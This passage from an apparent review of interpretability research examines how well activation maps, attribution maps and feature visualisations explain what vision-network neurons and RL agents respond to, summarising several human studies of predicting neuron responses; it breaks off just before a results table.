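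These were a couple of cases the researchers found by searching for errors, so they don't show how often overlays explain a mistake. The overlays were also attribution maps, which are harder to interpret than activation maps. In one frame, the saw group raised the estimate at one position and lowered it at the next. Hilton and colleagues suspect this happens because some things in the game occur together, such as coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. A network could add 1% to its estimate for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. A viewer who saw the −1% might wrongly conclude that the network treats walls as a bad sign.

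### What maps can show

One map can show where a neuron responded and roughly how large that area is. Maps for several images can show whether the response follows an object from place to place, and whether it persists after an edit, such as erasing the object or changing the background.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, relied on activation maps to study an agent that moves through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. To find out whether the network represented the cheese's position internally, they chose a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 neurons and a 16 × 16 map for each, and compared maps of the same maze with the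 cheese in different places. The bright patch on neuron 55's map moved with the cheese. By looking through the maps, they found 11 neurons whose maps showed this pattern.

Maps this coarse can't give an exact location. The maze is a grid of 25 × 25 squares, so each cell of the map covers about one and a half squares in each direction. In image classifiers the cells are often larger relative to the picture, and a bright patch may cover a whole wing even if the neuron responds to only a small part of it.

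An activation map can track something other than a visible object. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They inspected the maps of 96 neurons that carry information from one step to the next. Some were active on squares that a box had not yet reached. Each of these neurons corresponded to a direction, and its activity on a square meant that a box would later move in that direction from there. Together, their maps showed the route the network was planning. A feature image for such a neuron would probably mean little to a viewer. The researchers could interpret the maps because they could compare them with the moves that followed.

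Software can also use the locations in maps. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition to models that answer questions about images. It selects clusters of sparse autoencoder features relevant to the question, finds the parts of the image where they are most active, and strengthens the information from those parts. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a test of visual reasoning from 78.5% to 81.6%, with a gain of 9.5 points on questions about distance. A second model also improved on distance but lost 8.3 points on counting. The addition doesn't use feature images. However, it also changes the model in other ways, so the locations may account for only part of the gains.

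### Which property matters

If a neuron's response follows a yellow line around a maze, the activation map would be the same whether the neuron is responding to the colour, the shape or something that usually appears beside the line.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in simple mazes to investigate this kind of ambiguity. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Most of them strongly preferred the gem, as if they had learned to look for yellow. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

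This probably happens because a digital image stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line from either the red or the green part of the image. If it relies on green, a green line looks just like the line it learned to find. If it relies on red, the green line is hard to see and the gem is the better match. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on, so chance can determine which property an agent relies on.

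Colour channel was only part of the explanation. In mazes with a plain black background, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape. The study measured behaviour, not activation maps, but a map with a patch on the yellow line would not have distinguished between these agents.

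Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, later found a different pattern in agents trained to find objects in three colours and four shapes. They recorded which of two objects each agent reached first, and shape tended to influence the choice more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence of any shape or colour, and black had the weakest. A viewer therefore shouldn't assume that a neuron in a maze-solving network responds to colour, or to shape. Changing one property at a time shows whether the neuron's response depends on it.

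### Evidence outside the highlighted area

The part of the image that causes a response can be some distance from the highlighted cell, because each cell's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it, is larger than the patch beneath it. In a vision transformer, a process called attention also passes information between all positions, so any part of the image may influence any cell.

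*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature in CLIP's vision transformer that the researchers labelled "Despair". It was most active on a patch of floor in the background, so someone who saw only the activation map might have labelled it "floor". The researchers worked backwards through the network to estimate how much each part of the image had contributed to the activation, and found that the main cause was spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature responded only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face.

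One test of the method started with a blank image and added patches of the original, beginning with those ranked most important. If those patches caused the feature's activation, it should return quickly. It returned faster when patches were ranked by estimated contribution than by brightness on the activation map. Ranking by contribution was slightly better even for features whose maps seemed to highlight the right place.

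Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand to see how often the highlighted area didn't match what caused the activation. They found few mismatches in the early layers and the most in layer 22, where about 14% of the features had one. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. Even in layer 22, most maps highlighted roughly the right place, but a viewer can't tell from a map alone whether it is one of the exceptions. The problem should be smaller in networks without attention, such as GoogLeNet, although their receptive fields still extend beyond the highlighted cell.

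### Whether the network uses the response

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested whether the responses shown on activation maps affect the answers of a classifier that sorts aircraft photographs into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Each neuron in the layer Sharma studied has a 7 × 7 map. Sharma used a sparse autoencoder to turn the layer's activity into 8,192 features, then chose eight that seemed to correspond to things such as landing gear, cockpits and rows of windows. The experiments used the 50 image patches that activated each feature most strongly.

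Sharma first blurred the part of the photograph where the feature was most active, and compared this with blurring a random part of the same photograph. In a second experiment, Sharma left the photograph unchanged and set the feature to zero inside the network. The table gives the average drop in the score for the correct aircraft family, and how often the classifier's answer changed.

| What Sharma changed | Drop in correct score | Answers changed |
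|---|---|---|
| Blurred the most active cell | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blurred a random cell | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blurred 3 × 3 cells around the most active cell | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blurred 3 × 3 cells around a random cell | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero at its most active cell | 0.007 | 0% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

The maps evidently marked parts of the photograph that mattered to the classifier, but setting a single feature to zero made little difference. Blurring a 3 × 3 region removes everything in it, including what other features detect, whereas zeroing one feature leaves the others intact. Sharma concludes that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features and positions. Zeroing one feature at a time may also underestimate its importance if other features carry the same information.

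Random regions may contain sky or runway, so comparing the highlighted part with them doesn't show that it matters more than other parts of the aircraft. The results also varied between features. Blurring the larger region changed 54% of answers for a feature associated with the fairings under the wings, but only 4% for one associated with the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s.

A group can be important to a classifier even if it has no name. Akash and colleagues removed groups in order of importance and scored each method by how much the classifier's performance fell. On ImageNet, FACE's unnamed groups scored 0.939, compared with 0.902 for the groups named in advance. When the researchers instead added groups back in order of importance, the named groups scored slightly higher, at 0.973 compared with 0.952.

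### Checking the stories people tell about maps

A bright patch on a familiar scene makes it easy to invent an explanation of what the network is doing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers had tested such explanations when they were based on saliency maps, which are a kind of attribution map rather than activation maps. They found 46 claims based on these maps in papers about game-playing agents. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

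In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often make a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball to the top, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested the popular explanation that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. They shifted the whole wall of bricks sideways and found that the highlighting weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The network's response depended on where the tunnel was, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

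Saliency maps were also a poor guide in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where they often highlighted the score displayed on the screen. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways. These changes made the agent play worse to varying degrees, but the highlighting on the score hardly changed. The researchers concluded that saliency maps can suggest explanations but not confirm them.

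Saliency maps often depend on blurring or masking pixels in ways that never occur in the game. Activation maps avoid this weakness, but explaining behaviour from a highlighted patch is just as risky with them. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating what is highlighted, what the network has supposedly learned and what behaviour should result, so that an experiment can prove the claim wrong.

Mini and colleagues did this for the 11 neurons that seemed to track cheese. If these neurons mainly carry the location of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from another maze should matter only when the cheese is in a different place in that maze. The researchers tested this in 200 mazes, at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in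 11% when it was in the same place. The neurons therefore affected behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, but the 11% suggests they carried some other information too.

In another test, researchers changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations, giving neuron 55 a high value at a chosen point on its map. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is good evidence that later layers use the location on the map, but it doesn't show whether the neuron represents where the cheese is or an instruction to go there, since either would produce the same behaviour.

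The edits could not send the agent everywhere. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the typical probability that the agent would take each step towards the chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited neuron 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 neurons. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of detecting cheese that the researchers had not found by looking at maps.

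Hilton and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about saws in CoinRun, where deleting the saw group made the agent only partly blind to them. To delete a group with recipe $v$, they altered the next layer's weights using

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\|v\|^{2}},$$

where $I$ leaves the activity unchanged and the second term removes whatever part of it matches the recipe. This can damage other groups that share neurons with the deleted one. In the ear-and-wheel example, deleting the ear recipe would change the wheel recipe from (0, 1, 2) to (−0.4, 0.2, 2). The CoinRun groups had little overlap, because each consisted almost entirely of one neuron.

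The researchers also deleted the group for enemies moving left. The share of levels lost to those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, while losses to enemies moving right rose from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies in the game can change direction, so the smaller rise doesn't necessarily mean the label was wrong.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their interpretation of the Sokoban maps in two ways. They first erased what the neurons had stored from the previous step. Erasing this from the 59 neurons that seemed to hold the planned route reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 neurons. The larger number of neurons doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a drop of 41.3%.

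They then rewrote the maps to indicate a different move. When they changed the neurons for both box and agent movements, the agent made the new move 88.1% of the time. Changing only the neurons for the agent's own movements worked 53.2% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that these neurons have an effect only when the agent is not pushing a box. However, the researchers could find no pattern in 21 of the 96 neurons.

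## Do these pictures help people predict what a neuron responds to?

Feature images help people predict what excites a neuron, but photographs that excite the neuron usually help more. The evidence comes mainly from three studies by overlapping teams in Tübingen, Germany, who showed people pictures for a neuron and then tested them on photographs they had not seen. People often scored 80% or more, where guessing gives 50%. These scores overstate how much the pictures help, because the researchers chose the easiest test photographs they could find, and people can sometimes pick the right one without knowing what the neuron detects.

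### One trial of the forced-choice task

Borowski and colleagues designed the forced-choice task that the later studies adapted. In one of their trials, the right side of the screen shows nine feature images that strongly excite a neuron in GoogLeNet's layer 4a, and the left side shows nine that minimise its response. The participant has to pick which of two photographs in the middle excites the neuron more.

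One of the photographs shows a frog. The images on the right contain eyes and earthy colours, so the frog seems a good match. But the images on the left also contain eyes, along with shapes that look like limbs, and a frog has those too. The participant has to decide which resemblance matters, and can take as long as they like. To answer, they click a number next to one of the photographs, from 1 for "not confident" to 3 for "very confident". A green frame then appears around the correct photograph, which in this case is the frog. Eight of the ten participants answered correctly for this neuron. When they saw photographs instead of feature images on both sides, nine did. (Each participant had a different pair of test photographs, so not all of them saw the frog.)

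To work out the correct answers, the researchers ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and ranked them by the neuron's activation, averaged over all positions in its activation map. In each trial, the weaker photograph came from the bottom 20 and the stronger one from roughly the top 110. They chose these extremes to find out how well people could do at best. Because the activation is averaged over positions, the task is about what the neuron responds to, not where in the photograph it responds.

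Participants didn't need to know anything about neural networks. The researchers told newcomers that the images on the right were a computer program's "favorite images" and asked which of the two photographs would be another favourite.

### Feature images compared with photographs

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with image-recognising networks answered questions about 45 neurons from nine layers, once with feature images, once with example images and once with no reference images. They were right 82% of the time with feature images and 92% of the time with example images. Without reference images they did little better than chance, so both kinds of image evidently helped. Borowski and colleagues had included the example images as a simple baseline and did not expect them to help more than the feature images. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds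 faster with example images and were very confident much more often.

In the second experiment, ten participants knew about such networks and 13 did not. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the experts, but expertise clearly wasn't necessary.

This experiment also varied the number of pictures. With one strongly exciting image and nothing on the left, people scored 64% if it was a feature image and 73% if it was a photograph. (The 64% is from the results section; the abstract gives 65%.) With nine images on each side, they scored 72% with feature images and 91% with photographs. Extra pictures helped in both cases, but much more with photographs.

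In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison online with 260 crowd workers. Half saw feature images and half saw example images.

| Experiment | Reference images | Feature images | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
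| Borowski and colleagues, 23 people | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 people | One strong | 64% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 260 crowd workers | Nine strong, nine weak | 65% | 84% |

Example images beat feature images every time, by between 9 and 19 points. The 82% for feature images is their highest score in the table and isn't typical. Crowd workers scored 17 points lower, but they saw a subset of the neurons from the first experiment, so different neurons are probably not the main reason. They answered only nine main questions each, while people in the laboratory answered 45 for each kind of picture. The laboratory group also got feedback after every question, and several said this taught them new strategies.

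Published feature images tend to be attractive ones, so they may give a misleading impression of the rest. Researchers had picked nine of the 45 neurons in the first experiment because they looked interpretable. Borowski and colleagues compared these with the randomly chosen neurons and found that people did slightly better on the picked ones. The difference was significant only when the team pooled the results for feature images and example images. Hand-picking seems to matter less than one might fear, at least for this task.

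One objection is that the comparison favours example images, because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that we explain a neuron mainly to understand how it behaves on natural images. This is a good reply for deciding which picture to show someone. But it doesn't establish that feature images contain less information about the neuron, since some of that information may not help people compare two photographs.

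The feature images also excited the neurons about ten times as strongly as the example images did, so the two sets were not equally extreme. The researchers tried to correct this by stopping the search early, when the response matched that of a photograph, but the resulting images had less contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

Feature images also did better than photographs for some neurons, despite the averages. For one neuron in layer 5b, nine of the ten participants were right with feature images and four with photographs. For another in layer 4d, four were right with feature images and nine with photographs. Ten answers per neuron is not many, but these results are some reason to think that the two kinds of picture could complement each other.

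All these feature images were made with the method in *Feature Visualization*. People have since done better with images from newer methods such as VITAL, but those studies used different neurons and participants, so their scores aren't directly comparable to the 92% for photographs here.

### Feeling sure and being right

People's opinions of the feature images did not match how well they could use them. Before the main experiments, Borowski and colleagues showed participants feature images and example photographs for three neurons, and asked them to rate how intuitively the feature images explained the photographs, from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). The researchers had chosen neurons that other researchers considered easy to interpret, but the average rating was about neutral, and individuals disagreed widely. Participants in the second experiment rated the feature images again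 at the end, after practising with them, and the ratings rose significantly for only one of the three neurons, by a small amount.

Four participants said that their first "gut feeling" about the feature images was more reliable than further thought, and a few found the images exhausting to interpret. This fits the idea that participants were matching colours, textures and shapes without forming an explanation they could put into words. They did mention colours, edges, repeated patterns and small structures when the researchers asked how they had decided.

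When Borowski and colleagues looked through individual trials, they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image", and could not explain it. Neurons that people found easy tended to have reference images with clear objects or shapes, such as dogs on one side and humans on the other. Hard ones had reference images that varied a lot, showed nothing people have a concept for, or suggested both answers at once, as with the frog. Feature images were not easiest to use for early layers, which detect simple things such as stripes, although the researchers had expected them to be. One early neuron seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. This was obvious from the photographs, but the stripes in the feature images seemed to run in random directions.

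People's confidence is also a worse guide to whether they are right with feature images than with photographs. The crowd workers who repeated the experiment seemed more confident with feature images than the laboratory participants had been, although they were right less often. In the later study of nine networks, described below, the most confident answers with photographs were correct more often than the least confident ones for almost every network, but with feature images this was true of two networks at most.

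### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The forced-choice task was a poor test of the supposed advantage of feature images, which is that they separate what causes a neuron's response from what merely accompanies it. If they do, someone who has seen the feature image should be better at predicting how the response changes when part of a photograph disappears.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in the main experiment of their 2021 paper. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and covered a different part of each with a plain square. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the neuron more. The researchers illustrated the task with a photograph of a bird and a dog, and a neuron whose feature images looked like birds. The square covered the bird in one copy and the dog in the other, so the right answer was the copy in which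 the bird was still visible.

In the real trials, a computer tried the square everywhere in the photograph and kept the two positions that left the neuron's response lowest and highest. The square was 90 pixels wide, or 40% of the image's width. The test covered 18 neurons from nine layers of GoogLeNet. The participants were 323 crowd workers and two experts, the paper's first two authors. Each crowd worker saw only one type of reference image, and the main analysis used the 50 workers for each type who had passed all the attention checks.

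People were right 60% of the time with no reference images and 67% of the time with feature images, according to the results section (the abstract gives 68%). But they also scored between 66% and 67% with every other type of picture, including ordinary example images. A mixture of five example images and four feature images was no better than either alone, despite the hope that the two would complement each other. Feature images helped, but the experiment showed no sign of the special advantage claimed for them.

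The result for blurred photographs is the most relevant to activation maps. The researchers blurred each example image except for one square patch. A computer chose the patch that excited the neuron most when the rest was blurred. This showed participants where to look in all nine photographs. If the main difficulty with example images is not knowing whether the neuron responds to, say, the bird or the branch, the blurring should have removed much of it. Yet people did no better with the blurred photographs than with the ordinary ones.

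This is evidence against expecting too much from highlighting, but it has limits. The clear patch covered about a sixth of the photograph, enough to include an eye and most of the face around it, so it narrowed down the possibilities less than a detailed activation map might. The blurring also removed surroundings that could have helped people recognise what they were looking at. Participants saw highlighted regions only in the reference images. Showing them the neuron's activation map for the test photograph would have nearly given away the answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how useful a map is on the photograph someone is trying to understand.

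People could reach 60% with no reference images because neurons often respond to the most prominent thing in a photograph, and a square covering a patch of sky rarely matters. The researchers tested two simple rules that ignore the neuron, and each scored 63%. One was to choose the copy whose main object was less hidden, with the score averaged over three researchers who judged the objects separately. The other was to choose the copy where the square covered the less varied area, such as plain sky. People with pictures therefore did about four points better than these rules. When the researchers combined the three sets of judgements about the main object by majority vote, the first rule reached 70%, higher than the average for people with any type of picture. A vote among three people isn't quite a fair comparison with individuals working alone, but the result suggests that the pictures contributed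 little.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. The two experts had designed the task and had good reason to try hard, but they did only 1–6% better than the crowd workers. The low scores may reflect problems with the task as well as the pictures. If even its designers score around 70%, the range of scores may be too narrow to tell a good type of picture from a mediocre one. A square of fixed size may also miss part of the pattern that matters, or cover several things at once.

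Results varied much more between neurons than between types of picture. One neuron in layer 5a seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black, and people did well on it with almost any reference images. They did worse than chance on a neuron in layer 3b. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the neuron, as one would expect if they had only a rough idea of what it detects.

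### Larger and newer networks

Most of this work studied GoogLeNet, a small network by later standards. There was reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to understand, since a network with more neurons might not have to pack several features into each one, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the original forced-choice task to test this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

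The researchers compared nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images collected from the web. One was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The researchers chose 84 neurons at random from each network and had 30 people answer a question about each neuron. They tested 767 neurons and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers. They analysed the 76,000 responses that passed their checks, which included easy questions to catch people who were not paying attention.

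Scale did not make neurons' responses easier to predict. With example images, people scored about 80% on every network, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. People did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were not easier to predict. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of at least ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice, so it could have missed smaller ones.

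Example images again beat feature images on all seven networks where the researchers compared them. (They left out feature images for the two vision transformers because they knew of no method they trusted for making them.) With feature images, scores tended to fall as networks became more accurate, but the cause may be the pictures rather than the networks. The researchers adjusted two important settings for each neuron, but the method came from work on GoogLeNet, and Fel and colleagues found that it breaks down on newer networks. The flat results for example images are better evidence about the effect of scale, because finding the photographs that most excite a neuron doesn't depend on this method.

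Training a network to resist adversarial examples improved its feature images. People scored significantly higher with feature images from the resistant ResNet-50 than with those from the ordinary one, and higher than with those from any other network except GoogLeNet. This makes sense if unclear feature images come partly from the same quirks that adversarial examples exploit. Photographs were still far more helpful than feature images for the resistant network.

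Within each network, people understood some neurons much better than others, and the researchers looked for a way to tell in advance which ones would be easier. They tested whether a neuron is easier to understand when its activation maps have a sharp bright patch instead of a diffuse glow. The contrast in a neuron's maps had almost no relationship with people's scores. The correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Neurons that responded to fewer photographs were not reliably easier either. High contrast in a neuron's activation maps is therefore not a sign that people will be able to predict what it responds to, at least when they see example images without the maps.

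Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons with people in this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Partly because of this expense, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed an automatic measure in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

### Less extreme photographs

In all these experiments, people compared a photograph from the very top of the neuron's range with one from the very bottom, so a score of 80% may overstate how well they understand the neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the task harder for two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method on web images, by keeping the same reference images but choosing less extreme test photographs. In the mildest version, the photograph with the stronger response came from the 99th percentile, meaning that only about 1% of photographs excited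 the neuron more. In two harder versions, it came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

Scores with example images dropped drastically after even the mildest change, and fell further as the photographs became less extreme. With feature images, a small increase in difficulty brought people close to chance. Neurons that people found easy at first did not reliably stay easy, so a high score on the original task doesn't show that people understand a neuron more generally.

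The 99th percentile is still an unusually strong response. In a collection of 1.28 million photographs, like the one the researchers used, only about 13,000 would excite the neuron more. Someone investigating why a network misclassified a particular photograph will often be looking at much weaker responses, so the scores on the harder versions are more relevant to them than the 80%.

The harder versions may be unfair if a neuron responds very strongly to one thing and moderately to another, because the reference images would show only the first while the test photographs might contain the second. The researchers looked at how often neurons gave each level of response and found a single smooth hump, with no separate cluster at the top, which they took as a sign that moderate and strong responses have similar causes. This is weak evidence, because they show these distributions for 15 neurons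 from GoogLeNet, not for the networks in the harder test, and a neuron that responds to both cats and cars could also produce a smooth hump. But if people failed for this reason, it would still be a problem with the pictures, because images of a neuron's strongest responses would be leaving out much of what it usually does.

### Getting the answer by elimination

Another weakness of the original task is that participants can use the images on the left, which the neuron responds to least, to rule out one of the photographs. Colin and colleagues give an example in which it is hard to tell what the images on the right have in common, but easy to see that the neuron is "not a corn detector". A participant can still answer correctly by rejecting the photograph that resembles the left-hand images.

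Borowski and colleagues already knew that people did this. In interviews after their first experiment, a few participants said the choice was trivial if they could spot the weaker photograph. This was one reason for the second experiment, in which some trials had no images on the left. But the interviews could not show how much elimination raised the scores.

Colin and colleagues measured it with a control experiment on two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the images on the left but replaced those on the right with photographs from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Such photographs reveal little or nothing about what excites the neuron, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1–62.0%), and 46 people scored 53.6%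 on ViT-B/32 over 1,840 trials (51.3–55.9%). Both intervals are above 50%, so neither result is likely to be luck.

A score of 60% on ResNet-50 therefore doesn't show that people have learned what its neurons respond to. The baseline also differs between the networks, so comparing their scores directly is risky. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but when Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's baseline from its score, ViT-B/32 was ahead.

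But subtraction is not the only reasonable correction. Suppose that the reference images reveal the answer on a fraction $u$ of trials, and that on the rest people do only as well as they would with uninformative images. If $b$ is the baseline and $p$ is the score with the real images, then

$$p=u+(1-u)\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{p-b}{1-b}.$$

This divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. People gained 23 of a possible 40 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 of a possible 46.4 for ViT-B/32.

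| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with informative images | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

By this measure the networks are nearly tied, at about 57%, so the reversal depends on the choice of correction. If people scored 100% on both networks, subtraction would still rank ViT-B/32 higher, by 46.4 points to 40, only because its baseline was lower. The division assumes that people either learn the answer from the right-hand images or get nothing from them, but they probably combine weak clues from both sides.

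The baselines are uncertain too. Within their confidence intervals, the difference could be as high as 24.9 points for ResNet-50 and as low as 24.1 for ViT-B/32, even before allowing for error in the original scores. The control experiment is strong evidence that the task inflates scores by different amounts for different networks, but much weaker evidence that people understand ViT-B/32 better than ResNet-50.

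Elimination tells people something about a neuron: what it ignores or what suppresses it. Someone who knows only that a neuron does not respond to corn can predict its response to a photograph of corn, but not to most other photographs. This limitation may partly explain why scores fell so sharply when the test photographs became less extreme. Elimination may also explain some of the correct answers that had puzzled Borowski and colleagues.

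Photographs help people more than feature images do, even when people cannot work by elimination. When Borowski and colleagues showed people one strongly exciting image and no weak images to rule anything out with, they scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a feature image. Both scores are above chance, so people learned something from the exciting images themselves. With nine images on each side, the gap grew to 19 points. Elimination may have contributed to the larger gap, since it is probably easier to see that a test photograph resembles other photographs than that it resembles synthetic images. Nine photographs may also be more informative than nine feature images.

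The occlusion task also avoids this shortcut, because all its reference images strongly excited the neuron and the researchers also tested people without reference images. People scored 60% without them and 67% with them, which gives about 18% by the same formula, compared with 57% for example images in the forced-choice task. The two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but people seem to be much better at recognising a photograph that excites a neuron than at knowing which part of it the neuron's response depends on.

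Colin and colleagues concluded that forced choices are a poor way to compare networks. In their main study, people did clicking and describing tasks, which they could not answer by ruling out a wrong photograph.

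## Can people point to where a feature responds without being able to name it?

People can sometimes point to where a feature responds in a new photograph even when the feature is hard to name. The main evidence is the study in which Colin and colleagues asked people to click and describe instead of making a forced choice. But when they compared whole networks, people's ability to locate features and their ability to describe them mostly rose and fell together. We also can't tell from the study whether a map helps someone who doesn't know what the feature is.

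### Two tasks with the same pictures

The features came from six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images so that people can adapt them to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All four are the same size as ViT-B, so ViT-B is the fairest model to compare them with.

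Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. For one photograph from each of 559 broad classes, they then chose the three features that mattered most to its classification. Some features were chosen for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

For each feature, participants saw a feature image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly excited the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. The instructions warned them that the feature image could look "a little bizarre or unnatural", and that the feature was not necessarily the main object in the photographs. In the clicking task, participants then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

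About 440 people took part online. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the practice trials, answered every attention check correctly and finished in a normal amount of time.

### Scoring a click

The heatmaps came from a method introduced in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The method hides random parts of a photograph many times and records the feature's response each time. Parts that tend to be visible when the response is strong appear bright in the heatmap.

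A good click lands on a bright part of the new photograph's heatmap. But some heatmaps have one small bright spot and others glow almost everywhere, so the same brightness can mean different things. The researchers therefore converted brightness to a percentile. If $p$ is the percentile of the clicked point and $p_\mu$ is the percentile of the heatmap's average brightness, the localizability score is

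$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex]0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the average lies at the 70th percentile, as it might when a small patch is much brighter than the rest, a click at the 91st percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85, and a click at the 35th percentile scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25. A click on the brightest point scores 1. The results below are these scores multiplied by 100.

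Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but it is the score for clicking on a point of average brightness. Someone who clicked at random would average $0.75-p_\mu/2$, which is 0.40 in this example and would be 0.30 if average brightness lay at the 90th percentile. Random clicks therefore score lower on heatmaps with a small bright spot.

A more serious problem is that people may just click on the main object. The researchers chose features that mattered for classifying photographs, and many of these probably respond to the main object. The study had no group that clicked without seeing pictures of the feature, so we don't know how well people would score from this habit alone. In the earlier task with covered photographs, a similar rule of thumb did almost as well as people who saw pictures. The habit might also favour ViT-S and ViT-B, because they were trained specifically to name what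 is in a photograph.

### Scoring a description

Nobody knows the correct description of most features, so the researchers used two indirect measures of what they call semanticity. One of these, plausibility, measures how well a description fits the pictures. For each of the nine photographs, they cropped a 96 × 96 pixel square around the brightest point of the heatmap. They then used CLIP to score how well the description matched each square, and averaged the scores. Plausibility ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with pictures of a different feature averaged 0.19.

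Scoring descriptions against the squares favours more specific ones. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 when CLIP compared them with the full photographs. With the squares, "stingray" scored 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29.

The researchers used CLIP for the scoring even though it is also one of the six networks, which could bias the results. When they repeated the scoring with six other models that compare text with images, ViT-S or ViT-B came first and SigLIP came last every time, even when SigLIP was used for the scoring.

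Agreement measures how similarly people describe a feature. The researchers used a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the similarity between every pair of descriptions of the same feature. They measured agreement for about 300 features per network, with equal numbers from each tenth of the range of clicking scores.

Neither measure shows that a description is right. If a feature responds to the edge of a beak, "bird" will probably fit all nine squares, and several people may well write it. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct way to check a description against the feature.

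### Results for the six networks

The table shows the median for each network, except for confidence, which is an average.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
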